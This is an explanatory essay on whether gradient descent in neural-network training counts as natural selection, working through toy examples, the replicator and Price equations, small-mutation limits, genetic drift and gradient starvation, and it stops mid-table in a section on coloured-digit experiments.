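# Gradient descent as a selection process: which solutions training removes and which it strengthens

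## How gradient descent changes a network and what counts as selection

Gradient descent is the standard method for training artificial neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers, chatbots and most other current AI. A network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training starts with random parameter values and repeatedly changes them a little, in the direction that reduces a measure of the network's mistakes. People often describe this in evolutionary terms, saying that training "selects" useful behaviour and weeds out the rest. The online essay *Optimisation* lists gradient descent on Atari games in the same column as bacteria that develop antibiotic resistance. Whether the comparison explains anything depends on what changes in a network during training and on what biologists and philosophers mean by selection.

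### The update rule

The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. An image classifier that gives the correct label a low probability has a high loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly and all the others stayed put. Training applies one rule over and over:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

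Cohen (2026), in *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, writes it as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t),$$

where $w$ is the list of parameters, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size, also known as the learning rate. A parameter with a positive slope goes down, one with a negative slope goes up, and one with zero slope stays exactly where it is. The rule uses only the slopes at the current setting. The formula is short, but Cohen argues that this is the simplest optimisation algorithm that researchers still do not understand in deep learning.

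The loss is an average over training examples, so the gradient is too. Erden and Faltings (2025) point out in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* that a parameter therefore ends up at a compromise when examples pull it in opposite directions. Calculating the full average at every step takes a lot of computation, so engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a small random draw of examples called a mini-batch. Because the gradient is only an estimate, any single step points only roughly downhill.

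Gradient descent removes parts of a network that increase the loss, but it leaves parts that have no effect on the loss unchanged, because their gradient is zero. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step and so gradually removes these parts too. If weight decay multiplies their parameters by 0.999 at each step, they halve in size about every 700 steps.

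### A choice between two behaviours

Suppose a model has two possible behaviours, A and B, and only two parameters, a score (called a logit) for each behaviour. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Both logits start at 0, so each behaviour has probability 0.50. The target is A.

The usual loss for such a choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. Its slope for each logit is the behaviour's probability minus its target value, and the target values are 1 for A and 0 for B. That makes the gradient (0.50 − 1, 0.50 − 0), or (−0.5, +0.5). One step of size 1 moves the logits to +0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of A rises to about 0.73. Further steps look like this:

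| Steps taken | Logits of A and B | Probability of A | Probability of B | Next gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | (−0.50, +0.50) |
| 1 | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 | (−0.27, +0.27) |
| 2 | 0.77, −0.77 | 0.82 | 0.18 | (−0.18, +0.18) |
| 3 | 0.95, −0.95 | 0.87 | 0.13 | (−0.13, +0.13) |
| 4 | 1.08, −1.08 | 0.90 | 0.10 | (−0.10, +0.10) |

The push against B equals B's current probability, so it weakens as B becomes rare. After $n$ steps, B's probability is close to $1/(2n)$, which is about 0.5% after a hundred steps and 0.05% after a thousand. It never reaches zero, because $e$ to any finite power is positive.

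Small changes to the set-up leave B with a much higher probability. If the target is A in nine out of ten training examples and B in the tenth, the average gradient is zero once B's probability reaches 0.10, and the probability stays there however long training lasts. If the target is always A but weight decay shrinks each logit by 1% per step, the gradient and the weight decay balance when B's probability is about 0.02.

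### What a solution can be

Adding the same number to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, so logits of 0.5 and −0.5 give the same probabilities as logits of 10.5 and 9.5. This tiny model therefore has a line of parameter settings that behave identically, and bigger networks have far more. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, fitted one cycle of a sine wave with a network of 30 hidden units, each with three parameters. The output is a sum over the units, so their order doesn't matter, and reversing the sign of all three of a unit's parameters also leaves its contribution unchanged. These two operations alone can turn a typical setting of the 90 parameters into about $3 \times 10^{41}$ settings that compute the same function.

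Besides these exact duplicates, a network can also fit the same examples with functions that differ on other inputs, because it has far more parameters than the examples require. Engineers add the extra parameters because, as Erden and Faltings explain, they help gradient descent get out of poor compromises. Two functions that agree on every training input have the same training loss, and whatever makes training more likely to produce one than the other is called inductive bias.

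The word "solution" can mean a parameter setting, which is one exact list of numbers. It can also mean a function, the mapping from inputs to outputs that many settings share, or a circuit, a part of the network's computation that does an identifiable job. One network may hold several circuits for the same job. For example, a model that learns addition might contain both a stored table of sums from the training data and a general procedure for carrying digits. "Training selected the procedure" could then be a claim about where the parameters ended up, about the model's answers to unfamiliar sums, or about one circuit growing while the other shrank. The table could gradually disappear without changing any of the model's answers on the training data.

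### Natural selection and selection for a property

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes as perhaps the most commonly cited summary of evolution by natural selection. It has three conditions:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in their bodies, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential reproduction: the variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
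3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

Lewontin deliberately specified no mechanism of heredity and did not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster. But he did require reproduction. He reports a view of life's origin in which the earliest complex molecules formed without acting as templates for their own production, so they had no heredity and natural selection could not act on them. This requirement makes it awkward to apply the theory to a single network that never copies itself.

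In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Elliott Sober (2008) defends the distinction between "selection of" and "selection for", which he had illustrated in a 1984 book with his son's toy. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs, with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. Shaking the cylinder sends the smallest balls to the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, there is selection *of* green balls, because they are the ones that reach the bottom. But there is selection *for* smallness, because the balls got through on account of their size, and a small red ball would have dropped just as far.

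To say there was selection for a property is thus to make a claim about causes. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, uses the example of hearts, which pump blood and also make a thumping noise. The two traits always occur together, so they spread together. But only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce, so there was selection for pumping and not for thumping. An experimenter could check this by muffling hearts that still pump, or by stopping the pumping and keeping the noise. *The natures of selection* objects that there is no principled way to decide which features of a population count as contributors to fitness. The objection has less force in training, because engineers write the loss as a formula.

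The causal question is easy to answer for a single parameter, because the gradient gives the effect on the loss of changing that parameter alone. It is harder to answer for the properties that people care about. Imagine a classifier whose training photographs of dogs all show grass, while none of its other photographs do. A network that responds to grass and a network that responds to dogs get the same low loss, and in each network that response is what lowers the loss. But the label that either network would give to a dog on snow has no effect on the training loss, because no training photograph shows one. Training therefore cannot select for that label, which can only come along with what training does select for, as the colour green does in the toy.

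### What could play each role in training

In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked why people compare the two processes at all, and one reply suggested the movement of the bacterium *E. coli* as a better match for gradient descent. *E. coli* swims in a roughly straight line when its flagella turn one way and tumbles at random when they turn the other. The more food it senses, the more it swims straight. A single cell can reach food this way without a population or offspring, so nobody would call the process natural selection.

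That is a fair picture of one training run, in which a single network moves downhill. Describing training as selection requires identifying what varies and what wins. The candidates are nearby parameter settings that the network might have moved to, circuits inside it, and behaviours that it samples. Which of them fits depends on the mechanism under discussion.

Whitelam and colleagues study a related procedure that repeatedly mutates a single network by adding a small independent random number to every parameter. If the loss does not rise, the procedure keeps the mutation. If the loss rises, it keeps the mutation with a probability that falls as the rise gets larger, and otherwise restores the old parameters. The researchers prove that in the limit of very small mutations, the average path over many such runs is exactly gradient descent, with a step size of $\beta\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma^2$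 is the variance of the mutations and $\beta$ measures how strictly the procedure rejects those that raise the loss. The procedure has variation, retention and rejection, but does not need a population.

Ordinary training, however, doesn't generate these mutants. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient, gets all the slopes from a single backward pass through the network, so the losing candidates exist only in the mathematics. The noise also differs, because mutations change each parameter independently, whereas a mini-batch moves together all the parameters that its examples affect. The comparison with mutation explains the direction of small steps well, but it is a poor guide to anything that depends on large steps or on the shape of the noise.

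Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, defines cumulative selection without requiring reproduction. A system undergoes it if its state varies at random, some states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. The last condition is a kind of memory, and a combination lock with 23 letter wheels shows how much it contributes. At one random guess per second, finding a particular 23-letter phrase would take about $10^{25}$ years, but it takes about ten minutes if each correct letter stays fixed once found. Arthur counts SGD as a case of the same process. The parameters vary from step to step, changing quickly at settings far from the optimum, where gradients are large, and slowly at settings near it. A small step size provides the memory.

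He concedes that the gradient biases the variation, and compares this to selective breeding. The comparison seems to overstate the similarity. A breeder chooses among animals that already exist, but gradient descent on the full dataset lowers the loss without any random variation after the starting values. A network can also persist without succeeding. On a flat plateau where the loss is high, the gradient is tiny, so the network changes as little as one that has solved its task.

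Circuits look more like a population, since a large network contains many partial computations from the start. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent this way, as amplifying the weight patterns that reduce error and diminishing the others. Circuits lack heredity, however. According to *Coupled Hebbian learning and evolutionary dynamics in a formal model* (2015), which is about brains, heredity among circuits would require a circuit that has reached a good solution to transmit its contents to circuits that did worse. The update rule strengthens a successful circuit in place but doesn't copy it to others. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, hold that processes can meet Lewontin's conditions to varying degrees. Circuits are close to one of their marginal cases, in which things such as empires grow at different rates without clear acts of reproduction.

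*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* adds that nothing in training regenerates the variation, so the cycle of variation and selection does not repeat. That would make gradient descent a sieve, much like Sober's toy, and Arthur denies that a sieve performs cumulative selection, because it only filters a fixed stock. But training changes the circuits themselves, while the toy leaves each ball the same size. The sine-wave network started with parameters of around 0.01, which make its output almost flat at zero, so training had to build a sine wave rather than strengthen a small one that was already there.

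Sampled behaviours come closest to meeting Lewontin's conditions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several different answers to the same question, a reward scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The answers vary, some score better than others, and the changed probabilities carry over into the next round of sampling, which largely serves as heredity. The replicator and Price equations, two standard descriptions of how selection changes a population, also apply most obviously here. In the choice between A and B, by contrast, the target raised A's logit directly and would have done so even if the model had never produced A.

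## The equations that gradient descent shares with natural selection

The replicator equation gives the speed at which a type's share of a population changes. If type $i$ has share $x_i$ and fitness $f_i$, and $\bar f$ is the average fitness of the population, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

A type's share of the population grows if the type is fitter than average, and it grows faster the more common the type already is. For separate generations, *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (Harper and Safyan, 2020) gives the rule as $x_i' = x_i f_i/\bar f$. Each share $x_i$ is multiplied by the type's fitness $f_i$, then divided by the average fitness $\bar f$ so that the shares still add up to one.

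Now let the types be candidate models, each with a loss $L_i$. Multiply each share by $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale:

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,e^{-\eta L_i}}{\sum_j x_j\,e^{-\eta L_j}}.$$

This is the generation-by-generation rule with $e^{-\eta L_i}$ as the fitness. When $\eta$ is small, $e^{-\eta L_i}$ is close to $1-\eta L_i$, and the share changes by about $\eta\,x_i(\bar L - L_i)$, which is one short step of the replicator equation with minus the loss as fitness. If the losses stay fixed, this rule and the replicator equation match exactly for any $\eta$, because both change the log of the ratio of any two shares by the same amount.

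Suppose a type with a 1% share has twice the fitness of all the others. Its odds start at 1 to 99 and double every round:

| Round | Odds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 2 | 4 : 99 | 4% |
| 4 | 16 : 99 | 14% |
| 6 | 64 : 99 | 39% |
| 7 | 128 : 99 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 : 99 | 91% |

A type that starts at about 1% of the population and has twice the fitness of the rest outnumbers them in the seventh round. With a step size of $\eta = 1$, twice the fitness means a loss lower by about 0.69. At a tenth of that step size, the same difference in loss takes 67 rounds to produce the takeover. A type whose share is exactly zero never appears, however low its loss would have been.

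Harper and Safyan point out that the replicator equation can itself be a form of gradient ascent on average fitness, if distance is measured with the Fisher information metric. Under this metric, a move from 1% to 2% is much longer than a move from 50% to 51%. With ordinary distance, gradient ascent gives each type a growth rate of $f_i$ minus the plain average of all the fitnesses, and the factor $x_i$ disappears. The difference is large for rare types. If two types have fitness 2 and 1, the fitter one grows from one in a million to half the population in 1 unit of time under ordinary gradient ascent, compared with about 14 under the replicator equation.

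Some replicator equations don't follow the gradient of any function. In rock-paper-scissors, a strategy's fitness depends on what the others are playing, and the population can circle forever around an even mix. Gradient descent on a fixed loss can't do this when its steps are tiny, because returning to an earlier point would require the loss to rise. So the shared mathematics covers selection with fixed fitnesses, which describes training on a fixed dataset fairly well but doesn't fit much of ecology.

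### From the Price equation to Frank's law

The Price equation follows an average instead of the shares. Let type $i$ have share $q_i$ and parameter value $\theta_i$ before a round, and $q_i'$ and $\theta_i'$ after it. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2017), in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, gets there from the product rule:

$$q_i'\theta_i' - q_i\theta_i = (q_i'-q_i)\,\theta_i + q_i'\,(\theta_i'-\theta_i).$$

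Add this up over all types, and define relative fitness as $w_i = q_i'/q_i$, whose average is always 1. The first term becomes the covariance of fitness with the parameter, and the second becomes a fitness-weighted average of the changes within types:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta).$$

For example, suppose half the population has $\theta=0$ and relative fitness 0.8, and the other half has $\theta=1$ and relative fitness 1.2. Their shares become 40% and 60%, so the average $\theta$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This increase of 0.1 equals the covariance between relative fitness and $\theta$. If copying also adds 0.02 to every individual's $\theta$, the second term is 0.02.

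Fitness here is a type's share of the population after a change divided by its share before, so the equation doesn't depend on biology and holds for any change in any population. Frank illustrates this with commuters who switch between cars and trains.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, goes on to fit a straight line of fitness against the parameter. The covariance equals the slope of that line times the variance of the parameter. In the example the slope is 0.4 and the variance 0.25, which gives 0.1 again. With many parameters, the slopes form a list $f$ (the force) and the variances and covariances form a matrix $M$ (the metric). Frank names the second Price term the bias, $b$, and adds a random term $\xi$ with mean zero:

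$$\Delta\bar\theta = M f + b + \xi.$$

Frank gets to a single network by letting the population shrink around its average. The slope of the fitted line then becomes the gradient of performance, which is minus the gradient of the loss. The variance shrinks to zero, so it can no longer supply the metric. He argues that the update uses only the matrix, and that it makes no difference whether the matrix describes a real population or an engineer chose it. This step is valid algebra, but it also removes the population from the derivation.

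Common training methods differ mostly in the metric and the bias. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss. Adam, arguably the most common optimiser in deep learning, divides each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size and adds momentum, a running average of past gradients.

| Method | Metric | Force | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance of traits | Slope of fitness on traits | Changes in traits between parent and offspring | Chance |
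| Gradient descent | Step size | Minus the gradient | None | None |
| SGD | Step size | Minus the gradient | None | Mini-batch error |
| SGD with weight decay | Step size | Minus the gradient | Shrinkage towards zero | Mini-batch error |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature | Minus the gradient | None | None |
| Adam | Step size divided by recent gradient size | Minus the gradient | Momentum | Mini-batch error, rescaled |

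The loss $50x^2 + \tfrac12 y^2$ illustrates what the metric does. At the point (1, 1), its gradient is (100, 1). Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 moves $x$ to its best value but $y$ only from 1 to 0.99. Newton's method divides each slope by the curvature in that direction, 100 for $x$ and 1 for $y$, and reaches the minimum in one step. A population would head in the same direction as Newton's method if it had a hundred times as much variance in $y$ as in $x$. Selection pushes populations some way towards this distribution of variance, because it removes variation fastest in the directions where fitness falls most steeply. Frank treats this depletion as a handicap, because the population can hardly move in those directions until mutation restores the variance.

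It is hard to see what kind of update would violate the law. Even a program that overwrote the parameters with arbitrary numbers at every step would satisfy it, because $b$ and $\xi$ would include whatever the gradient didn't account for. Frank calls the law at this stage "simply a notational partition". It helps show that weight decay and momentum enter an update in the same place, or that Newton's method and a population's variance play the same role, but it doesn't show that a network in training undergoes selection.

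### The limit of small mutations

A stronger claim would start from a population that mutates and reproduces, and arrive at gradient descent. Take a very large population of networks whose parameters scatter around an average in a Gaussian bell curve, with variance $s^2$ in every direction. Let a network's fitness be $e^{-bL}$, where $b$ sets how harshly selection punishes loss. If the cloud is small, the loss across it is nearly a straight slope with gradient $g$. A network displaced from the average by $\delta$ then has a density proportional to $e^{-|\delta|^2/2s^2}$ and a fitness proportional to $e^{-b\,g\cdot\delta}$. Multiply the two and complete the square:

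$$e^{-|\delta|^2/2s^2 \,-\, b\,g\cdot\delta} \;\propto\; e^{-|\delta + b s^2 g|^2/2s^2}.$$

The result is the same bell curve with its centre moved by $-bs^2g$, so the population's average moves by one step of gradient descent with step size $bs^2$.

With $s = 0.01$ and $b = 100$, the step size is 0.01. A slope of 0.5 moves the average by 0.005, or half a standard deviation. A slope of 5 would move it by five standard deviations, to a region that held about one in 3.5 million of the original networks. A population of a few thousand has no networks there to select, so the formula fails long before the loss stops being linear.

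Curvature also limits the match with gradient descent. If the loss curves upwards with second derivative $h$, the shift shrinks to $bs^2g/(1+bs^2h)$ and the variance shrinks by the same factor, so the match is good only while $bs^2h$ is far below 1. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) derives a similar condition for the breeder's equation, in which a population's average traits change by the genetic covariance matrix times the gradient of log average fitness. The variance in every direction must be small given the curvature near the peak. The paper compares this with Ronald Fisher's argument about single mutations. A mutation aimed straight at an optimum a distance $d$ away helps only if it is shorter than $2d$, because a longer one overshoots and ends up further from the optimum than it started. Unlike a random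 mutation, the breeder's response always points uphill, so a short enough response always helps.

Biologists took this limit for their own reasons. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) traces the assumption of small mutation steps to Darwin's thinking about continuous traits and to a 1918 paper by Fisher. The limit leads to the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics, which describes a population of a single type moving smoothly across a fitness landscape. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) takes a different slow limit, in which the population keeps its full range of types. Exponential weighting by fitness then becomes the replicator equation with an extra term that spreads the population out, as mutation does.

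### What the proofs assume

Whitelam and colleagues analysed a procedure that accepts or rejects random mutations of a single network, instead of using a population as in the derivation above. Its step size is $\beta\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the mutations and $\beta$ plays the role of $b$. This is half the population's step size because the two procedures treat downhill mutations differently. Small mutations come in mirror-image pairs, one downhill and one uphill. A population gives the downhill mutant more descendants than average and the uphill mutant fewer. A single network can only accept a downhill mutation once, so all of its progress comes from rejecting uphill ones.

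The proof allows any architecture and any loss that has a gradient, but it concerns an average over runs, and individual runs are noisy. Only a larger $\beta$ reduces this noise. With smaller mutations, a run needs more steps to make the same progress, so it accumulates just as much noise. The average can also be misleading on a bumpy loss. If half the runs settle in one valley and half in the next, their average lies on the ridge between them.

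When $\beta$ is infinite, the procedure rejects every mutation that raises the loss. The average step still points down the gradient, but its length is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$ however steep the slope is, whereas ordinary gradient descent takes longer steps on steeper slopes. The researchers tested this case on their sine-wave network, and the average of 1,000 runs closely followed the matching form of gradient descent. The published version of the work adds tests on deep networks.

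Mutations need not be Gaussian for selection to follow the fitness gradient. Suppose a parent splits into an exact clone and a mutant, mutations are equally likely in all directions, and the mutant's chance of replacing the clone rises smoothly with its fitness advantage. For a tiny mutation, that chance is about one half plus a constant times the mutation's component along the gradient. Averaging the step over all directions cancels the one-half terms and leaves a step along the gradient. The argument extends to a large population if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one arrives. It requires a fixed fitness function and no exchange of genes.

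In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic start from a population genetics model in which selection is strong and mutations are rare, so selection acts on each mutation separately. The matching algorithm tries many random changes to a network, measures the loss for each separately and keeps the best. They prove that its update converges on average to the SGD update as the number of trials goes to infinity and the step length to zero, provided that the loss is smooth nearby and the gradient isn't zero. In a small enough ball around the current parameters, the loss is approximately linear, so the best point is at the edge of the ball in the direction of steepest descent, and with enough trials one of them lands near it. With finitely many trials, the best one deviates from that direction, and the researchers treat this error as extra noise, comparable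 to neutral drift in a small population.

### Genetic drift and the noise in training

Genetic drift is random change in a population's make-up that is unrelated to fitness, as when a forest fire happens to kill the deer with the best digestion. In *Direct From Darwin*, the Yale philosopher Daniel Grimmer (2026) argues that the noise in SGD differs from drift despite their apparent similarity, and he derives what drift would have to look like in an optimiser.

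Grimmer calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative". It sorts the parts of an algorithm under evolutionary headings, but it can't be used to determine whether a population could carry out the algorithm. He objects that Whitelam and colleagues' rule for accepting mutations, with its "evolutionary temperature", comes from statistical physics. His own model assumes a very large asexual population, continuous genes, fitness that doesn't depend on the rest of the population, and Gaussian mutations with a fixed variance $\mu^2$.

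His first theorem is essentially the bell-curve derivation with mutation added. Each generation, the average moves up the slope of log fitness by an amount proportional to the variance, and the variance then grows by $\mu^2$. The descendants of a single individual begin with no variance, so selection doesn't move the average in the first generation. After that the step size is $\mu^2$, then $2\mu^2$, then $3\mu^2$. Eventually the population becomes too spread out for the straight-slope approximation to hold.

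Grimmer's remedy is to stop following the whole cloud and follow a randomly chosen slice of it. A Gaussian cloud splits into narrower Gaussian clouds with scattered centres, and the variance that each slice loses reappears as scatter among the centres. Choosing a slice at random therefore gives the tracked average a random kick, and this kick is the genetic drift. Since the variance is also the step size, the size of the kick follows from bookkeeping:

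$$\text{noise variance} = \mu^2 - (\text{new step size} - \text{old step size}).$$

Suppose $\mu^2$ is 0.0001. If the step size stays at 0.01, the noise has variance 0.0001 at every step. Cutting the step size to 0.0095 in a single step raises the noise variance to 0.0006. Raising the step size by 0.0001 removes the noise, and a larger increase in a single step is impossible because mutation can't widen the population that quickly. Engineers who warm up the step size from a small value would have to keep each increase within that limit.

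Ordinary SGD mostly fails this test. With a constant step size and no added noise, it matches natural selection only with a mutation rate of zero, and only where curvature is negligible, because selection near an optimum uses up the variance and nothing replaces it. Most runs lower the step size towards the end, and the match then requires noise that standard training doesn't add.

Mini-batch error can't take the place of drift, because in Grimmer's scheme it corresponds to a changing environment. Each batch is like a year of unusual weather that affects every member of a generation. If two parameters have gradients in the ratio 2 to 1 on every training example, mini-batch error always moves them in that ratio, whereas drift that is equal in all directions would not. Once a network trained on squared error fits every example exactly, every example's gradient is zero, so mini-batch error vanishes,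 but drift would continue. Frank's law includes both mini-batch error and drift in the term $\xi$.

Adam needs two changes to fit Grimmer's model. The model requires the variance to be set before the current gradient is known, but Adam includes the current gradient in the average that sets its step sizes. Using the average from one step earlier fixes this. Momentum is a bigger obstacle because it keeps Adam moving where the current gradient is zero, and in Grimmer's model only drift can move a population there. His altered version turns momentum into extra variance along the direction of past progress. The update has the full momentum effect when the current gradient points the same way as the past ones, and none when the two are at right angles. On a standard test function shaped like a narrow, curving ridge, the altered Adam still moved along the ridge. The ridge's steep sides limited noisy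 gradient ascent to tiny steps, and it wandered almost at random.

Whether evolution lacks momentum is debatable. Harper and Safyan add momentum to the replicator equation as an influence from earlier generations that fades over time, and suggest that epigenetic marks and cultural transmission could carry it. In their continuous version, setting momentum to 0.9 cuts the time to converge to about a tenth. Grimmer's conclusion about Adam holds for populations that inherit only genes.

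His paper avoids the problem he finds in Frank's work, because it derives updates from a population and can rule some of them out, whereas standard Adam fits Frank's law unchanged. But the paper shows only that an algorithm with special noise added simulates one lineage in an idealised population. This is more useful to a biologist who wants a fast simulator than to someone asking what happened inside a network trained in the usual way.

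### Where the match ends

These results all describe the next step, or an average of next steps. They don't determine where a long run ends when many settings share the lowest loss. In the replicator equation, two types of equal fitness keep the same ratio, so the type that was more common at the start stays more common.

The same thing happens with parameters. Take a model that outputs $a x_1 + b x_2$, trained on a single example with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and a target of 2. Every setting with $a + b = 2$ has zero loss. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent raises both parameters equally and stops at (1, 1). Starting from (1, 0), it stops at (1.5, 0.5). A population centred on (0, 0) with three times as much variance in $b$ as in $a$ ends up around (0.5, 1.5). Given the new input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, the three solutions output 1, 1.5 and 0.5. Selection for low loss explains why all three reached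 the line $a + b = 2$, but their positions on it depend on the starting point and the metric. A population subject to drift would keep moving randomly along the line.

The methods also differ greatly in how much information each step provides. Backpropagation computes every slope at once, while a mutating population has to find them by trial and error. In high dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient. By Kucharavy and colleagues' formula, a random change to 100 parameters has about one chance in 14 quadrillion of falling within 45 degrees of the gradient. Mutation can still make progress, because about half of all tiny changes lower the loss a little. But in a network with a million parameters, only about a thousandth of a typical mutation's length lies along the gradient.

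Gradient descent can also improve a thousand parameters in the same step. In an asexual population, a thousand beneficial mutations that arise in different individuals compete with one another, and a lineage can't acquire mutations from other lineages. Sexual reproduction can combine them, but Grimmer's proof excludes it.

Populations have their own advantage over gradient descent because they can occupy several places at once. Grimmer imagines a maze with flat corridors, walls that kill anything that touches them, and higher ground beyond the exit. Gradient descent that starts deep inside the maze never moves, because the gradient there is zero. A large population spreads along every corridor by mutation and loses the members that hit the walls, but eventually some member reaches the exit.

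A single parameter vector has no equivalent of this spread. In round six of the takeover described earlier, the population is 39% one type and 61% the other. If the types are networks, averaging their parameters in those proportions generally produces a third network that behaves like neither. The average is usually worse than both networks even when they compute the same function and differ only in the order of their hidden units. Within one trained model, the closest equivalent to population shares is the probabilities it gives to its possible outputs, which reinforcement learning changes according to an equation related to the replicator equation.

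## Which patterns in the data are learned first

A network learns some patterns in a dataset long before others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the timing exactly for a very simple linear network, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by a second. A single matrix could compute the same functions but would learn them differently.

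The correlations between inputs and targets split into separate patterns, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. In a table of animals, one pattern might link being a bird to having feathers, wings and a beak. The strength $s$ of a pattern measures how strongly the two combinations go together across the training data. The network represents the pattern with a weight $a$ in the first layer and a weight $b$ in the second, and their product $u = ab$ measures how far it has learned the pattern. When training on squared error, the network has fully learned the pattern when $u = s$.

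The gradient changes $a$ at the rate $b(s-ab)$ and $b$ at the rate $a(s-ab)$, so each weight learns slowly while the other is small. If the two start out equal, they stay equal, and

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u),$$

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. This is logistic growth. It starts slowly, is fastest at half strength and levels off at $s$. A pattern that starts at $u_0$ reaches half strength at time $\ln(s/u_0 - 1)/2s$. From $u_0 = 0.001$, that is 1.33 for a pattern with $s=3$ and 3.45 for one with $s=1$:

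| Time | $u$ for the pattern with $s=3$ | $u$ for the pattern with $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 |
| 1.33 | 1.5 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| 3.45 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 |

The second layer causes the delay. With a single layer the equation would be $du/dt = s-u$, and every pattern would reach half strength at time 0.69. The extra factor $u$ has the same effect as the share $x_i$ in the replicator equation. The learned fraction $x = u/s$ obeys $dx/dt = 2s\,x(1-x)$, which is the replicator equation for a type with a fitness advantage of $2s$ over one competitor.

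But each pattern here competes only with the part of itself that the network hasn't learned yet, not with the other pattern. The network would learn the weaker one at exactly the same pace if the stronger one were missing from the data, and by time 6 it has learned at least 99% of both. Unlike in the takeover described earlier, a difference in growth rate removes nothing unless training stops early. If training stops at time 2, the network has learned 98% of the strong pattern and 5% of the weak one. A pattern with $s=0.1$ would reach half strength only at time 23, so a dataset with many weak patterns will probably contain some that the network never learns.

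This independence requires uncorrelated inputs and weights for different patterns that start at right angles to each other. If training starts from small random weights, the patterns interfere somewhat and take longer to learn, but in simulations the formula was still a good approximation. It also roughly fitted a network with a nonlinear activation function (tanh), although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task.

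The hidden layer must also be wide enough to represent both patterns. A network with a single hidden unit can represent only one, and it ends up with the stronger one. The gradient is also zero when the network represents only the weaker pattern, but that solution is unstable, so a small disturbance grows until the stronger pattern has replaced it. This can fairly be called selection, because the patterns compete for the single hidden unit.

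### When a fast pattern blocks a slow one

Patterns can also interfere with each other in a wide network if they share an error signal. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this, in a case where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) gives a general account for networks trained with cross-entropy.

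In a choice between two labels, let $m$ be the logit in favour of the correct one. As in the choice between A and B, the push equals the probability of the wrong label, $1/(1+e^m)$. It is 0.5 at the start, when $m=0$, 0.12 when $m=2$ and 0.007 when $m=5$. The same push scales the updates for every feature of the example, so when one feature reduces it, the updates for the others shrink too.

Suppose each training example has two features that always indicate the correct label, the first with the value 3 and the second with the value 1. A model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. If both weights start at zero, the gradient raises them in the ratio 3 to 1, so the first feature supplies nine tenths of the logit. The total logit reaches 5, a 99.3% probability for the correct label, after about 15 units of time. At that point, the second feature alone would give a logit of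 only 0.5, or 62%. If the model had trained without the first feature, the second would have reached 93% in the same time.

More training helps little. Doubling the total logit to 10 takes about 145 times as long, and brings the second feature alone to 73%. By contrast, each pattern in the linear network above has its own error, $s-u$, which other patterns don't affect because the inputs are uncorrelated. Squared error alone wouldn't ensure this, since a model trained with it on two features that always occur together stops learning as soon as their sum is right.

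Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the network's final response to the second. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength that partly share training examples, in a very wide network that is trained with weight decay and stays close to its linear approximation. They also show it in a small ordinary network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two curved clouds of points. When the clouds overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the clouds just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this.

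Their experiment on coloured digits shows the harm starvation can do. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in images tinted red or green. The colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so recognising every digit perfectly would have given 75% accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy on test images |
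|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 23.7% |
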